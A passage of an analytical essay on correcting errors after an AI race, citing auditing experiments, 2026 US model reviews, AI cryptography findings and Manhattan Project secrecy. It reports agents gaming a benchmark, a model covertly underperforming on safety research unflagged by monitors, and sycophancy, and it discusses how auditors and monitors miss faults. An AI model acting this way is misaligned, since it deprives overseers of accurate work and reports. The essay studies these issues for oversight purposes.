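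For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw scores that would have let them improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. These differences are a good reason not to conclude that the agents have better ideas, but a winner could afford 150 attempts, since an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher costs $150.

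Chen and colleagues also took resources away from the agents. When the agents could not read each other's findings, their improvement on one problem fell from 23% of the maximum possible to 17%. Without a review of published research, it fell from 29% to 21%. These results are only suggestive because each figure comes from a single run, but they fit what happened when Los Alamos suspended its compartments. A born-secret rule would also leave the agents less published research to review.

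A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, and Chen and colleagues excluded those attempts. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses a more worrying case at OpenAI. On otherwise matched programming tasks, Astra met about 16% of the hidden requirements when OpenAI described the work as improving AI capabilities, but about 10% when OpenAI described it as safety research. OpenAI's monitors had not flagged such behavior in most of the sessions where its researchers first noticed it. An OpenAI researcher suggested that the model may find these tasks suspicious and be reluctant to refuse openly.

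An AI reviewer that quietly does poor safety work is not reliably doing what its controllers intend, so alignment success rules it out by definition. But the winner has to know that it has succeeded, and such a reviewer could help mislead it into thinking so.

### Judgments without a score

Chen and colleagues limit their claims to problems that somebody can already measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI without such a measure, by showing models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which one an experienced researcher had preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing, and none of the other models was clearly better than chance. Fable 5 scored 48% at low reasoning effort, so extra reasoning seems to help it.

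The human figure of 68% covers only pairs on which one researcher still had a strong and confident preference after discussing them with a colleague. When the researchers first scored proposals alone, they agreed 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. The models were at some disadvantage because they judged the proposals without any discussion, and a reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The test therefore gives little reason to trust a human expert working alone, but it suggests that people can reach fairly reliable judgments through discussion and that models do not yet reproduce those judgments.

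Correctness is also hard to define here. Anthropic notes in a summary of the work that human judgment has to serve as the standard on the tasks that are hardest to verify. If a model disagrees with the experts, the score cannot show whether it made a mistake or saw something they missed, so a winner that trusted its AI could always assume the AI was right.

One mistake the models made is especially relevant to governing. They often judged a proposal by how well it answered the question that had prompted it, even though the researchers' written instructions, which the models also saw, said not to focus on that. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs. An adviser with this habit would tell leaders which plan best meets their request and might not mention that they had asked for the wrong thing.

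AI also has trouble producing good research proposals. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers people in the same fields went on to publish. The AI proposals were much weaker, mainly because the AI was worse at turning a research direction into a concrete approach. In a blind expert review, the AI ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so they were probably weak ideas rather than opportunities people had overlooked.

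### Where the winner's errors fall

The line between measurable and unmeasurable faults runs through all three groups of errors that could remain after alignment succeeds.

An error in an AI system can be measured as soon as somebody suspects it. Once an engineer has written a few hundred test cases about dockers, agents like those in Chen's study could probably correct the system's notion of a civilian within days. Until those tests exist, the agents have nothing to work on. Chen and colleagues list unknown failures, for which no test exists, as the first weakness of their approach.

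Governance errors can be measured when there is a rule and a record of what was done. If a rule forbids searching journalists' messages, for example, an AI reviewer could check every logged instruction against it far faster than any inspector. It could not do this if the leadership had decided against keeping logs. Whether to keep logs and whether the rule is a good one are questions more like those in *TASTE*, but people's interests differ much more over them than over research proposals.

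Value choices mostly lack a target, and a badly chosen one can make things worse. Suppose the winner counts complaints from its AI systems and asks its agents to reduce the number. They would probably be very good at this. The count would fall whether or not the complaints were well founded, and the winner might take the drop as evidence that it treats its systems well. In *TASTE*, about a fifth of the disagreements between researchers arose because they weighted importance, feasibility and novelty differently. Testing would not settle such disagreements, and they would be much larger about what the winner owes its AI.

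So AI reviewers could plausibly replace many of the outsiders who test systems for known faults. The case is much weaker for replacing outsiders who notice a new kind of fault or object to the winner's aims. AI progress may change this for research judgment, where experts can agree on some answers. It is less clear what progress would look like on questions where experts don't agree.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

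A reviewer trained by the winner could share blind spots with the system it reviews because of both its trainers and its training data. If the people who decide what counts as a good review have never thought about dockers, they will not reward a reviewer for mentioning them.

Chen and colleagues' agents tended to take similar approaches. On the problem of telling users what they want to hear, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique, and on power seeking 95% did. On two problems the agents switched techniques when another scored better, but an unknown fault has no score to prompt a switch. The monitor that approved their methods was also Claude Opus 4.8, so the agents and the monitor would probably both miss any kind of flaw the model failed to recognize.

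Other results suggest that adding copies of the same auditor helps less than adding different methods. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues had an AI agent look for the hidden objective from the four-team game. A single agent found it only 13% of the time, partly because it tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. About four fully independent agents would do as well if one discovery were enough. Many of the additional agents therefore apparently added little, or the system that combined the findings sometimes overlooked a correct one.

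In *AuditBench*, the agent found one version's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts using ordinary chat. It succeeded in 15 of 16 when it had help from a second AI and a tool that let it write the beginning of the model's replies. More attempts using ordinary chat would have been a poor substitute for the second method.

None of these experiments tests directly whether a reviewer misses the faults it shares. In *AuditBench*, the examiner was a different company's model from the ones it examined, and it had no part in the training that gave them their faults. A direct test could work as follows:

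1. Train a subtly wrong concept into a base model, such as a notion of "civilian" that leaves out dockers, and build both a working system and a reviewer from it.
2. Add a second fault to the working system alone.
3. Choose another reviewer from an unrelated developer that is about as good at finding ordinary faults.
4. Have both reviewers examine the system many times without telling either what to look for.

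If the related reviewer does as well as the other reviewer on the added fault but worse on the inherited one, the difference measures the shared blind spot. The researchers could then run groups of copies to estimate the effective *n* in the survival model. If one copy finds a fault with probability *p* and a group finds it with probability *P*, the group is equivalent to ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p) independent reviewers. Bricken's figures of 13% for one copy and 42% for a group give about four. The researchers could also include a team from outside the AI industry, whose members might know what dockers do in wartime.

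### Stronger systems and leaders who don't listen

The winner's AI may be far more capable than anyone who examines it, and these studies provide little evidence about that situation. Most of the models they tested were weaker than the AI examining or repairing them. The nearest exception is an experiment in which Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The improved version reached an alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on the general index of ability they used and Opus 4.8 scored 158, whereas the gap between the winner's best system and a human inspector could be enormous.

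Such a gap could make faults easier or harder to find. A very capable aligned AI might notice that its idea of a civilian differs from ours and tell its controllers before anyone asks. It might also make decisions for reasons that no examiner can follow, so that examiners can't tell a mistake from a brilliant plan until the damage is done.

The experiments also stop once an examiner has named the fault or an agent has repaired it, so nobody has to admit a mistake, delay a military operation or give up power. They therefore provide evidence about *p*, the chance of finding an error, but not about *q*, the chance that leaders who are free to ignore the finding will act on it. AI companies' responses to outside reviewers such as METR, which evaluates AI systems, are more informative about *q* than any auditing game.

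## What AI governance in 2025 and 2026 shows

The evidence from AI governance so far comes from private companies in peacetime, and nobody has yet won the race. AI companies compete for customers, their employees can resign and talk to reporters, and they do not control the government that regulates them. A wartime winner would face less of this pressure and have stronger reasons for secrecy, so it might never make the kinds of corrections that companies made easily in 2025 and 2026. But these cases still show how the people in charge respond when somebody tells them about a fault.

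### A fault that users exposed

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, praised their poor ideas and encouraged their anger and doubts. Users posted examples online, and on April 28 OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI explained how it came to release the update in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured it. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the trial seemed to like it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

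So insiders had partly noticed the fault, but the company acted on it only after the public complained. In the survival model, *q*, the chance that leaders act on a finding, was low when the finding came from expert testers and close to 1 when it came from thousands of annoyed customers. Users in the trial could approve or disapprove of single answers, and people often like being flattered. Users saw the pattern when they compared answers in public. A winner could collect ratings from the whole population in secret and still miss what people would have noticed by talking to each other.

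This was an error about an AI system, although rewarding it for pleasing users was partly a value choice. A born-secret rule would probably have blocked the correction. A secret model would have had no public users to notice the flattery. Even if the winner had deployed it publicly, a rule covering all data on the use of advanced AI could have made it a crime to post a screenshot. But finding faults through public release exposes people to them. The flattery reached a very large number of people before OpenAI withdrew the update, and nobody would want to use this method to find faults in an AI that controls weapons.

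### What METR saw and the public did not

Some outsiders examine AI companies by invitation. In October 2026 METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that this was true, but more because the models had limited abilities than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

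METR and Anthropic therefore agreed on the answer but not on the reason. The reason matters more for the future, because good safeguards might keep working as models improve, but the models' abilities will not stay limited. A reviewer who could only report a pass or a fail would have passed Anthropic without mentioning the disagreement about the reason.

METR read some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, and came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who relied on the public version would have been too optimistic and couldn't have known it. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding the examples, since describing what a monitor misses helps anyone who wants to evade it, including an AI. METR told the public that the full evidence was worse, but did not publish the examples.

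The possible error here concerned the AI systems and how well the company could monitor them. Under a born-secret rule, METR could still have told Anthropic what it thought if METR's staff had clearances and an official agreed that they needed to know, but it could not have told anyone else. Outsiders would still have had only the more reassuring version.

METR also found gaps in how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring. This is mildly encouraging about *q*, but a company that invites critics is probably more willing than most to listen to them, and it can stop inviting them.

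### The US review of unreleased models

In 2026 the US government began to examine advanced models too, mostly in secret. In April, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gives a leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. It requires officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. This part of the order does not authorize compulsory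 licensing.

Ten days later the government forced a product off the market. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected users and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. According to the Brennan Center (2026), the government's action began as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) recounts the company's objection that the government was reacting to a narrow "jailbreak", a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. She describes the episode as a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went along. Anthropic restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government.

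The legal basis was doubtful. Officials used export controls, which can treat showing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the answers a model might give do not exist yet, and that the Commerce Department had said potential access does not count as an export. The department could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items instead, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

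Other companies could see what had happened. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, reports that the broad launch was approved on July 8 and argues that the program is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation is an unlikely ally of this left-leaning think tank, but its *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted when Trump signed the order that it would work as compulsory preapproval.

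The government finished its detailed framework for these reviews by the August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had read it or when companies would start using it. Even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing that month, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. By September the White House still had not published the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the government nor the companies have to release a review's results or even say whether one took place.

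In October, four months after the order, the legal publication Lawfare ran *The Many Open Questions* by Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress piece. Conner (2026) asked basic questions about the framework: which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. News reports had partly answered the first question. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* reported that the White House had told developers it would exclude models whose weights anyone can download. On the second, Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the document published.

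Conner's last question may matter most for error correction. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests American models and answers to a different government. If the framework stops companies from showing the institute unreleased models, the United States loses a reviewer that its own officials cannot overrule.

Then, on December 6, the news site Axios reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and sometimes slows them down. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares this to a "secret regulatory regime" and writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He names neither the models nor his sources. The models could include Mythos and Fable, which the government had pulled back publicly, but "rejected" suggests that it also stopped models the public had never heard of.

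That is hard to reconcile with what a White House official told CNBC in July. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* reports that the official denied that the government approves or rejects releases, and said companies still decide when and how widely to release their models. Both accounts could be accurate if officials only make requests and companies always comply. The practice could also have changed between July and December. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct without seeing the framework or any results.

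### Reasons for keeping the review secret

The government has serious reasons to review these models. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on June 11 that, according to the general who leads the NSA, Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) reports that an official gave the Associated Press a milder but still alarming account, in which the model identified weaknesses in sensitive systems during a test.

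Secrecy about the tests is also easy to defend. A published list of hacking tests would show foreign governments what American officials can detect, and developers could train their models to pass them. Semafor argued in August that the program is mainly useful for giving the government a head start on what is coming. This could help it attack and defend, and any government would want to keep that advantage private. The same article suggests that officials are hiding less than critics fear, because nobody yet has a reliable way to certify a model as safe.

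The NSA is a sensible choice of reviewer too. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models thoroughly, and he approves of its work so far. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the NSA's review of the company's Astra model "productive", although he has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the agency.

In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that no government will let private companies hand out cyberweapons based on assurances that are only probably true. Before Fable returned, Anthropic had to show officials how its filters made the model refuse dangerous requests and where those filters might fail, and officials were eventually satisfied. This private review was a kind of error correction. Leicht still worries that information and power keep flowing in one direction, and he wants Congress, civilian agencies and outside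 groups to share control.

Most of these arguments justify secret tests better than secret rules. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may reasonably review such models before release, but notes that export rules have long combined public thresholds with secret test methods. She wants officials to publish how long reviews take and how they end, and to give developers written reasons and a right of appeal. A foreign spy would learn little from knowing, for example, that the NSA reviewed nine models in a year and delayed two.

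De Mooy points to two effects that are harder to defend. Roughly 100 organizations have early access to restricted models, and the government has not published how it chooses them. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving access to one political party before an election and refusing it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but secret criteria would make it hard to find out. De Mooy also writes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body that tests AI, to stop publishing its assessments of models, which had informed the public about the models' faults.

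The errors here are mostly governance decisions, such as who may release a model and who may use it first. A born-secret rule would have only partly hindered the June correction. Anthropic could not have argued in public that the jailbreak was narrow, and if officials had acted before the release, customers would not have noticed anything missing. But the company could still have negotiated in private, which seems to be how it got its models back. Officials could make the August decision without such a rule because they already controlled the document they declined to publish.

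The review also tests only how well a model can hack, which is much less than its critics and defenders sometimes imply. A month of hacking tests would not reveal that a model has an odd idea of who counts as a civilian. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift away from asking whether AI shares human values and toward protecting it from outside threats.

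The NSA's independence also depends on who builds the AI. The NSA does not answer to Anthropic, so its examination of Mythos counts as outside scrutiny. If the government built the model, the builders and the NSA would both answer to the president, so the same examination would be an internal check.

### Weaknesses announced without details

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government about the weaknesses and consulted it on what to disclose. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The weaknesses do not affect the government's "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers, and the companies say there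 is no immediate threat to the public.

Withholding the methods almost certainly protects people. A weakness in the mathematics cannot be patched quickly, because everyone who relies on it has to change systems. Britain does not plan to finish moving to the new standards until 2035, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. The NSA warned in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* that adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

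The public also loses less than usual, because the remedy doesn't depend on the details. A bank that knows only that it should move to the new standards can take the same steps as a fully informed bank, though it may not know which systems to move first. In the port town's case, however, nobody can correct the AI's notion of a civilian without knowing what is wrong with it.

Secrecy helps only until someone else makes the same discovery, which could happen soon. Two companies found weaknesses independently, and VandeHei reports that Google had also made progress, though less. The companies' statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

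The claim that there is no immediate threat is harder for outsiders to assess. VandeHei writes that the companies have not broken the encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, whether the threat is immediate depends on how much computing an attack needs, how fast the cost is falling and who can pay for it. To check this, a cryptographer would have to know the algorithm and the method. *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal article carried under that title by Hindustan Times, reported that it was not clear how significant the findings were.

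The best available check comes from another government. The technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told reporters that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. His agency agreed with the Americans that the threat was not immediate. His opinion has value because he did not answer to the companies or to Washington. But his agency and the NSA are close partners and may have relied on the same evidence, in which case they would count as fewer than two independent voters in Condorcet's sense.

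Outsiders can also watch what the insiders do. OpenAI and Anthropic have moved up their switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. British officials kept their existing timetable, under which the most important services switch by 2031, and said that about 70% of the country's internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. Neither response looks like panic. The companies are clearly in more of a hurry, but that may be because switching is easier for them.

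A few days earlier, outsiders had been able to check a different finding properly. On November 15 an Anthropic employee shared a 283-page paper with about 20 leading cryptographers who were about to meet at MIT. It described an attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of some post-quantum methods. The cryptographers set aside other work and studied it overnight, according to CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic*. Anthropic published the work on November 30. An independent panel of researchers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, then found no practical break in the standards in use, according to Knodel's *How to Respond* (2026). Reviewers told NPR that the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

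Anthropic had been even more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One attack in the paper weakened HAWK, an experimental digital signature method. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the government's standards competition the next day (Coin Insider, *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*).

| Finding, all in 2026 | What the finder disclosed | Who could check it | Result |
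|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK, July | The attack | Any cryptographer | The designers withdrew HAWK within a day |
| Attack on lattice cryptography, November | The full paper, first to selected experts and then to everyone | Invited cryptographers, then anyone | Reviewers found no practical threat |
| Weaknesses in cryptography now in use, December | That they exist, and which standards are unaffected | The companies and the governments they briefed | A faster move to the new standards |

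The cases in the table are not equally dangerous, which largely explains the difference in openness. HAWK was not protecting anyone's bank account.

Partial secrecy also caused problems. While only a few people had the November paper, rumors spread that Anthropic had broken RSA, one of the internet's most common forms of encryption, and company boards demanded answers that their security teams could not give. When the paper came out, NPR reported that fears of a devastating secret discovery had proved unfounded. Two days later, the NSA issued a warning based on a different discovery, which did concern cryptography in use. The cryptographers had been right about the paper, but the public had taken their verdict to mean that no devastating discovery was being kept secret, which the cryptographers could not have checked.

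Chris Peikert, a member of the review group, wants AI companies to give academic cryptographers their strongest models, enough computing time to test them and a record of the attacks that failed. Researchers could then estimate, without anyone publishing an attack, how close AI is to breaking widely used cryptography. But this would also let more people look for an attack with a real chance of finding one, and OpenAI and Anthropic are instead adding safeguards that stop their models from helping with such work. The safeguards hinder criminals, but they will also hinder independent cryptographers who want to check the companies' claims.

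If the reassurance is wrong, the error is about what AI systems can do. The timing of the warning was a governance decision, and outsiders have even less evidence for judging it. VandeHei reports that officials and companies had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. The dates of the discoveries would show how long they waited before telling the public, but might also help a rival work out which generation of models was good enough.

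A born-secret rule would not have blocked the December warning, because the government wanted to give it. But Anthropic used an advanced AI model to write the HAWK paper, so a rule covering all data on the use of such models could have required official permission before anyone could tell HAWK's designers that their method was weak.

### The unexplained seeds

The NSA has asked people to trust it on cryptography before. A US standard adopted in 2000 included several elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use to sign and encrypt messages. Anyone could repeat the procedure that generated each curve from a long number called a seed. The NSA supplied the seeds but did not explain where it got them.

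This worried some cryptographers, because an agency that knew of a secret weakness could have tried one seed after another until one produced a vulnerable curve. If one curve in a million had the weakness, about a million tries would probably be enough, and the published seed would look as random as any other.

Suspicion lasted until October 16, 2026, when Anthropic announced in *Claude Reveals ECDSA Curve Origins* that one of its internal models had worked out in less than half an hour how the seeds were generated. They came from an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started from a computer's clock. Someone not looking for a weak curve might well have done this, so a deliberate backdoor is now much less plausible. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography developer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

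The NSA was suspected of an error in a governance decision, but it seems not to have made one. Secrecy kept a sound choice under suspicion for 26 years, even though the seeds were public and a sentence about the generator would apparently have given nothing away. By the time people searched for an explanation, insiders were little help. An NSA employee remembered that the seeds came from a joke phrase, and searchers followed this false lead for years.

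A born-secret rule for cryptography would have stopped Anthropic from publishing the answer without permission, and a rule covering the use of advanced AI could have done the same. The NSA would then have lost the best evidence in its favor. A winner that chose its AI's values honestly but hid how it chose them could likewise be unable to prove its good faith to people who had reason to doubt it.

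## What secrecy protects, and for how long

Some of a winner's secrets, starting with the weights of its best model, would be dangerous to reveal, unlike the origin of the NSA's seeds. A rival who copied the weights would have the product of years of work and enormous spending, and a terrorist who copied them could remove the model's safeguards.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues for extreme protection in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He worries most that China will steal a model that can do AI research just before such models greatly speed up progress. China could then use it to automate its own research, which would erase even a large American lead. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making AI safe, but a lead of one or two months would leave none.

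A decisive lead in the AI race protects the winner from countries that have to build their own AI, but not from one that can steal the winner's. A terrorist group could be dangerous without catching up. Elsewhere in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner points to North Korea, which American officials believe has a biological weapons program but only a limited ability to engineer organisms. A stolen model might supply the missing skill, however far ahead the winner was.

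The winner must also hide its weaknesses. Some take years to repair, like the weaknesses in cryptography that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in December 2026, and anyone who knows the details can try to exploit them before they are fixed. A wartime enemy might prefer sabotage to stealing a copy of the AI. According to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a LessWrong post, sabotage alone could cause a catastrophe, and knowing how the data centers' defenses work would help a saboteur.

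### What Soviet spies obtained

These are good reasons for secrecy, provided that it works. The Manhattan Project is the best-documented attempt to keep a technology of this importance secret, and Soviet spies defeated it. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord reports an estimate that they passed on about 10,000 typewritten pages. Some of what they sent changed the direction of Soviet work:

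| Date | What the spies passed on | Why it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | A summary of Britain's MAUD report on how to build a bomb | Moscow had it about as early as American scientists did |
| March 1943 | Reactors could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium for a bomb | Soviet physicists had thought that reactors needed enriched uranium |
| September and October 1945 | Detailed designs for the plutonium bomb | The first Soviet bomb was a copy |

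Historians disagree about how much time this saved. Ord gives the usual estimate as one to two years. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites the historian David Holloway, who thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies, which implies a saving of two or three years. Gordin suspects that the Soviets checked the stolen data so laboriously that they may have saved no time, though the data did spare them a lot of uncertainty. But checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, so some saving seems likely.

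Even a small saving of time may have mattered. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought his new atomic bomb would keep the Americans out.

A thief could probably gain more from AI than the atomic case suggests. After receiving detailed designs in October 1945, the Soviet Union still needed almost four years to obtain uranium, make plutonium and test a bomb. Someone who stole an AI model's weights could use the model as soon as they had enough chips to run it.

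The atomic bomb project's security officials did not know that they had failed. They opened more than 1,500 leak investigations (Federation of American Scientists, *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, 2014). But *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) recounts that the project's own history claimed in 1944 that prompt action had kept spies from getting any substantial amount of information. British and American intelligence identified Klaus Fuchs, one of the two most important spies, only in 1949, after decrypting Soviet cables. A winner could similarly keep a secret from its own citizens for years when its main rival already had it.

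### Where secrecy worked and where it backfired

Secrecy probably slowed Germany's reactor work. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite would work well in a reactor, and Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and relied instead on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord thinks Fermi's silence probably kept Germany dependent on that plant. But he adds that Soviet physicists published accurate measurements of graphite in a leading journal, and the Germans apparently didn't notice.

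Szilard had less success keeping the chain reaction, the process that makes a bomb possible, secret, because an idea can't stay secret for long once many people are ready to think of it. He thought of it in 1933 and told few people, and over the next six years only one other physicist is known to have had the idea. After news of fission spread in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all worked it out within about a week of each other. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris rejected Szilard's plea for silence and published that spring.

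Ord also describes two occasions when secrecy backfired. Soviet scientists guessed that the United States was working on a bomb because the names of prominent physicists had disappeared from the journals. Later, officials realized that the first release of the Smyth Report mentioned reactor poisoning, a technical problem they had meant to keep secret, so they deleted the sentence from the second release. The Soviets compared the two versions line by line, noticed the deletion and learned that the problem was important.

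A defender of born-secret rules could use the second example to argue that if everything about advanced AI is secret, rivals can't learn which parts matter by looking for gaps. But the missing names would still show that a project exists, and using the AI to win a war would show that it works. Hiroshima revealed that an atomic bomb was feasible, which Ord considers one of the most important atomic secrets.

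### Hidden from Congress, but not from Stalin

Kokotajlo argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that the Manhattan Project's leaders managed to hide it from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He expects that China will likewise know roughly what is going on with AI while the American public does not.

Most of Congress knew very little. In 1944 it approved $800 million for the bomb under the heading "expediting production", and only seven or eight members knew what the money was for, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the reporter Catie Edmondson. In February 1945 Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, wrote in a *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that other members were growing impatient. He had told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, and refused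 to answer several other questions. The War Department had also refused to let a Senate committee led by Harry Truman visit the plutonium plant in Washington State.

Congressman Albert Engel threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being. The breakdown might have exposed wasteful construction, but it would not have helped Engel judge whether the country should build the bomb or how to use it.

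Kokotajlo is right about nearly every member of Congress, but not about its leaders, who knew what they were paying for. The comparison with Stalin is also fair, because Stalin's scientists had details of the bomb's design that even those leaders probably lacked.

It is harder to show that hiding the project from Congress helped the spies. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites Wellerstein's finding that Groves worried about Congress cutting off his money or investigating him after the war, and suggests that this worry may have drawn effort away from catching Soviet agents. But it also gives other reasons for the failure. The FBI and army intelligence were hostile to each other, and many of the best scientists sympathized with the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Germany and Japan apparently learned little, though they may hardly have tried. Ord thinks spying will remain very effective,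 but he acknowledges that only the Soviets had this much success.

Telling more legislators would also have been risky. Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, later recalled that one of the few members who knew about the bomb had told a reporter. Rayburn appealed to the reporter's patriotism, and the story never ran. If one of seven or eight carefully chosen members talked, a briefing for all 531 members of Congress would probably not have stayed secret for long.

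### Protecting the weights

In 2024 the research organization RAND published a report on protecting model weights that defines five security levels. The lowest, SL1, should stop amateur hackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first version of a detailed standard, explains that the highest level, SL5, should have a realistic chance of stopping the most capable states even when they make the theft a top priority. These states' spy agencies can have more than 1,000 staff and spend years on an operation, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). They might recruit an employee, tamper with hardware before delivery, or work out details of a model from a building's electricity use.

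Reaching SL5 would take time as well as money. In August 2026 RAND published a design for such a data center, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, with links that carry data in only one direction. But *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built from existing parts could have Chinese spying devices deep inside it, and that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. Staffing would also be a problem, because by some measures nearly half of the world's best AI researchers come from China, and the government might be unable to vet many of them.

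Security also slows research. Aschenbrenner argues that a country is better off progressing at 90% speed and keeping the results than progressing at full speed and having everything stolen. This is convincing if security slows research by only about 10%, but that figure is just an illustration. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that security strong enough to stop theft by a state would slow research a lot, including AI safety research.

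Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought that China could probably steal the weights despite companies' all-out efforts to protect them, and that only something like a government project could reduce the chance below 10%. If "probably" means at least 50%, the project would lower the risk of theft by more than 40 percentage points. That is more than twice the 19-point break-even figure in the worked example, so it could justify a great deal of secrecy even if only half of such thefts led to disaster. The estimate is one person's guess, but it is a serious reason to protect the weights.

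Guarding the weights doesn't justify hiding everything else. The 19 points were lost by going from twenty groups of critics to two, and guarding a file doesn't have to exclude that many people. Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's 2024 report, told AI Frontiers that most work in an AI laboratory doesn't require direct access to the full weights. Only the small groups who do need it would have to work under the strictest rules.

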